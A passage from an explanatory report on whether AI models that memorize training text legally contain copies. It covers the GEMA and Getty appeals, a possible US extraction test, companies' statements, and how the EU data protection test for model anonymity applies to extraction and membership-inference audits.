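The German court applied an EU rule that covers reproduction by any means and in any form, and it was enough that people could perceive the lyrics with the help of a machine. Under the English statute, the question is whether an object is a "copy". Storing a work electronically in any medium counts as copying in England too, so a judge there could find that a model with memorized lyrics contains a copy. But Smith adopted the experts' description of a model that learns "the statistics of patterns" and contrasted it with storage, whereas the German court thought the choice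 of description didn't matter. If Smith had been shown GEMA's transcripts, she would have had to decide whether a text that can be recovered from patterns is stored, and nobody knows how she would have ruled.

Neither appeal appears to have been decided by December 2026. *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*, an entry in an online case tracker, lists OpenAI's appeal as pending at the Higher Regional Court in Munich. Preiss and Hersey (2025), in *OpenAI appeal of German copyright ruling looks to focus on 'memorization'*, expected that appeal to depend on whether memorization counts as reproduction.

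In England, Smith gave Getty permission on 16 December 2025 to appeal on secondary infringement, according to Mondaq's *Getty Images v. Stability AI*. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* reports that the case had come up for hearing by early November 2026, and Legal 500's *The Gruffalo Goes To Court* (2026) still described the appeal as current on 23 November. If the Court of Appeal accepts Getty's argument about how the model was made, English law could go further than the Munich court did, because a claimant might not need to prove memorization.

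### What a US court might ask

No US court has yet decided whether a model is a copy of a work it has memorized. The Copyright Act defines copies as objects in which a work is fixed and from which people can perceive or reproduce it, directly or with the aid of a machine. In *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, Mark Lemley and A. Feder Cooper find that this definition doesn't settle whether a model is a copy when it may or may not produce the work. They predict that US courts will take a functional approach and treat a model as a copy only if the work is straightforward to extract from it.

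Whether the model contains a copy would then differ from book to book. Llama 3.1 70B generated nearly all of the first Harry Potter book from a few words, so it would contain a copy of that book. When Lemley and Cooper prompted it in the same way with the opening sentences of *Sandman Slim*, it wrote a different story. It did name the hero, James Stark, who wasn't in the prompt, but a model can know a character's name without holding the book's text.

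If a model contains a copy of a book, a company that downloads the weights to its own server makes another copy, even if nobody prompts the model for the book. The company could still argue that making that copy was fair use.

There are several objections to an extraction test:

- It separates the law from the technical facts. Lemley and Cooper themselves insist that memorized text is in the model whether or not anyone can extract it. The US Copyright Office took a broader view in 2025, that anything contained in the weights is a fixed copy, though Lemley and Cooper point out that it cited no case for this.
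- "Straightforward" has no agreed meaning. A court would have to decide how many attempts are too many. Even 100,000 per passage would bring out only a small part of what Llama 3.1 70B has memorized of *The Da Vinci Code*.
- The answer can change while the model stays the same. A researcher who finds a better prompt, or fine-tunes the model on another author's novels, may make a book easy to extract that was hard to extract the day before.
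- Wolters Kluwer objects from the other side that weights are closer to facts and statistics than to expression, so the law should look at outputs. But the post makes an exception for "pathological pockets of memorisation", and those are what the lawsuits are about.

Lemley and Cooper predict this outcome under current law, though they call it unsatisfying as policy. Lemley has represented AI companies in some of the lawsuits they discuss, but had no clients as of July 2026. The prediction seems plausible, since judges mostly see a model's outputs. The outcome would also make the auditor's query budget a central piece of evidence.

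An earlier US case shows how much a result can depend on the extraction method. In June 2025, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, a federal judge in California noted that an expert could not get any Llama model to produce more than 50 words and punctuation marks from the plaintiffs' books, even with prompts designed to extract them. The judge concluded that nobody could use Llama to read the books. But by Cooper and colleagues' measurements, Llama 3.1 70B has memorized much of *We Were Eight Years in Power* by Ta-Nehisi Coates, one of the plaintiffs. The expert's result may be accurate for the method used, but it is a poor guide to what the weights contain.

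### What the companies said

In comments to the US Copyright Office in 2023, OpenAI wrote that its models do not store copies of the information they learn from. Google went further and wrote that the model contains no copy of the training data in any format. Both statements are true if a copy means a separate file that someone can open, but too broad if it means text that someone can recover from the weights. The taxi article was recovered from GPT-4 in this way, and the Harry Potter text from Gemini 2.5 Pro.

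OpenAI's more recent wording is narrower. Deutschlandfunk's *ChatGPT-Firma geht gegen Urteil zu Nutzung von Liedtexten* (2026) reports that the company responded to the Munich judgment by saying its models store no copies of their training data that could simply be retrieved. An auditor can test that claim for a particular text if both sides first agree on what "simply" means.

### Personal data

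Data protection law is concerned with information about people, whatever the wording. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation doesn't apply to anonymous information, so developers have a strong interest in showing that their models are anonymous. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, set out a test in its Opinion 28/2024 in December 2024. Authorities have to judge each model separately. A model trained on personal data is anonymous only if both of these likelihoods are insignificant:

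1. that someone could extract personal data about people in the training data directly from the model, including by probabilistic methods;
2. that someone could obtain such data through queries, intentionally or not.

The authority has to consider every means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. It must take into account the cost and time required, the available technology, and other information an attacker may have. A model with open weights therefore needs tougher tests than a chat service, including probes and fine-tuning.

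Rates of word-for-word extraction are only partly relevant, because a model can retain a fact without its original wording. The most relevant measurement is how often an attacker recovers a true fact about a person, compared with how often the same attack succeeds on a model trained without that person's data. The test with the directory of 1,000 people makes this comparison. Membership inference, which the Board lists among the attacks to consider, also matters when a person's presence in the training data is itself sensitive. If a model were trained on a clinic's records, showing that someone's record was included would reveal that they had been a patient.

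An attacker's success can depend heavily on what else the attacker knows. In Tan and colleagues' experiment, no realistic number of random attempts would recover an identifier that appeared only once in the training data. But an attacker might already have a list of 20 numbers, one of which is right, and be able to read the model's probabilities. The 4.5 bits that the adapter stored on average would then make the right number about 23 times as probable as each of the others, raising the attacker's chance of choosing it from 5% to about 54%.

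The Board put no number on "insignificant", and a test that recovers nothing doesn't prove that the standard is met. If an auditor picks 3,000 people at random from the training data and recovers nothing about any of them, the true rate could still be as high as 0.1%, at 95% confidence. In a training set that covers 10 million people, that rate would mean 10,000 people. The auditor should report this upper limit along with the attacks used, since a stronger attack might recover more.
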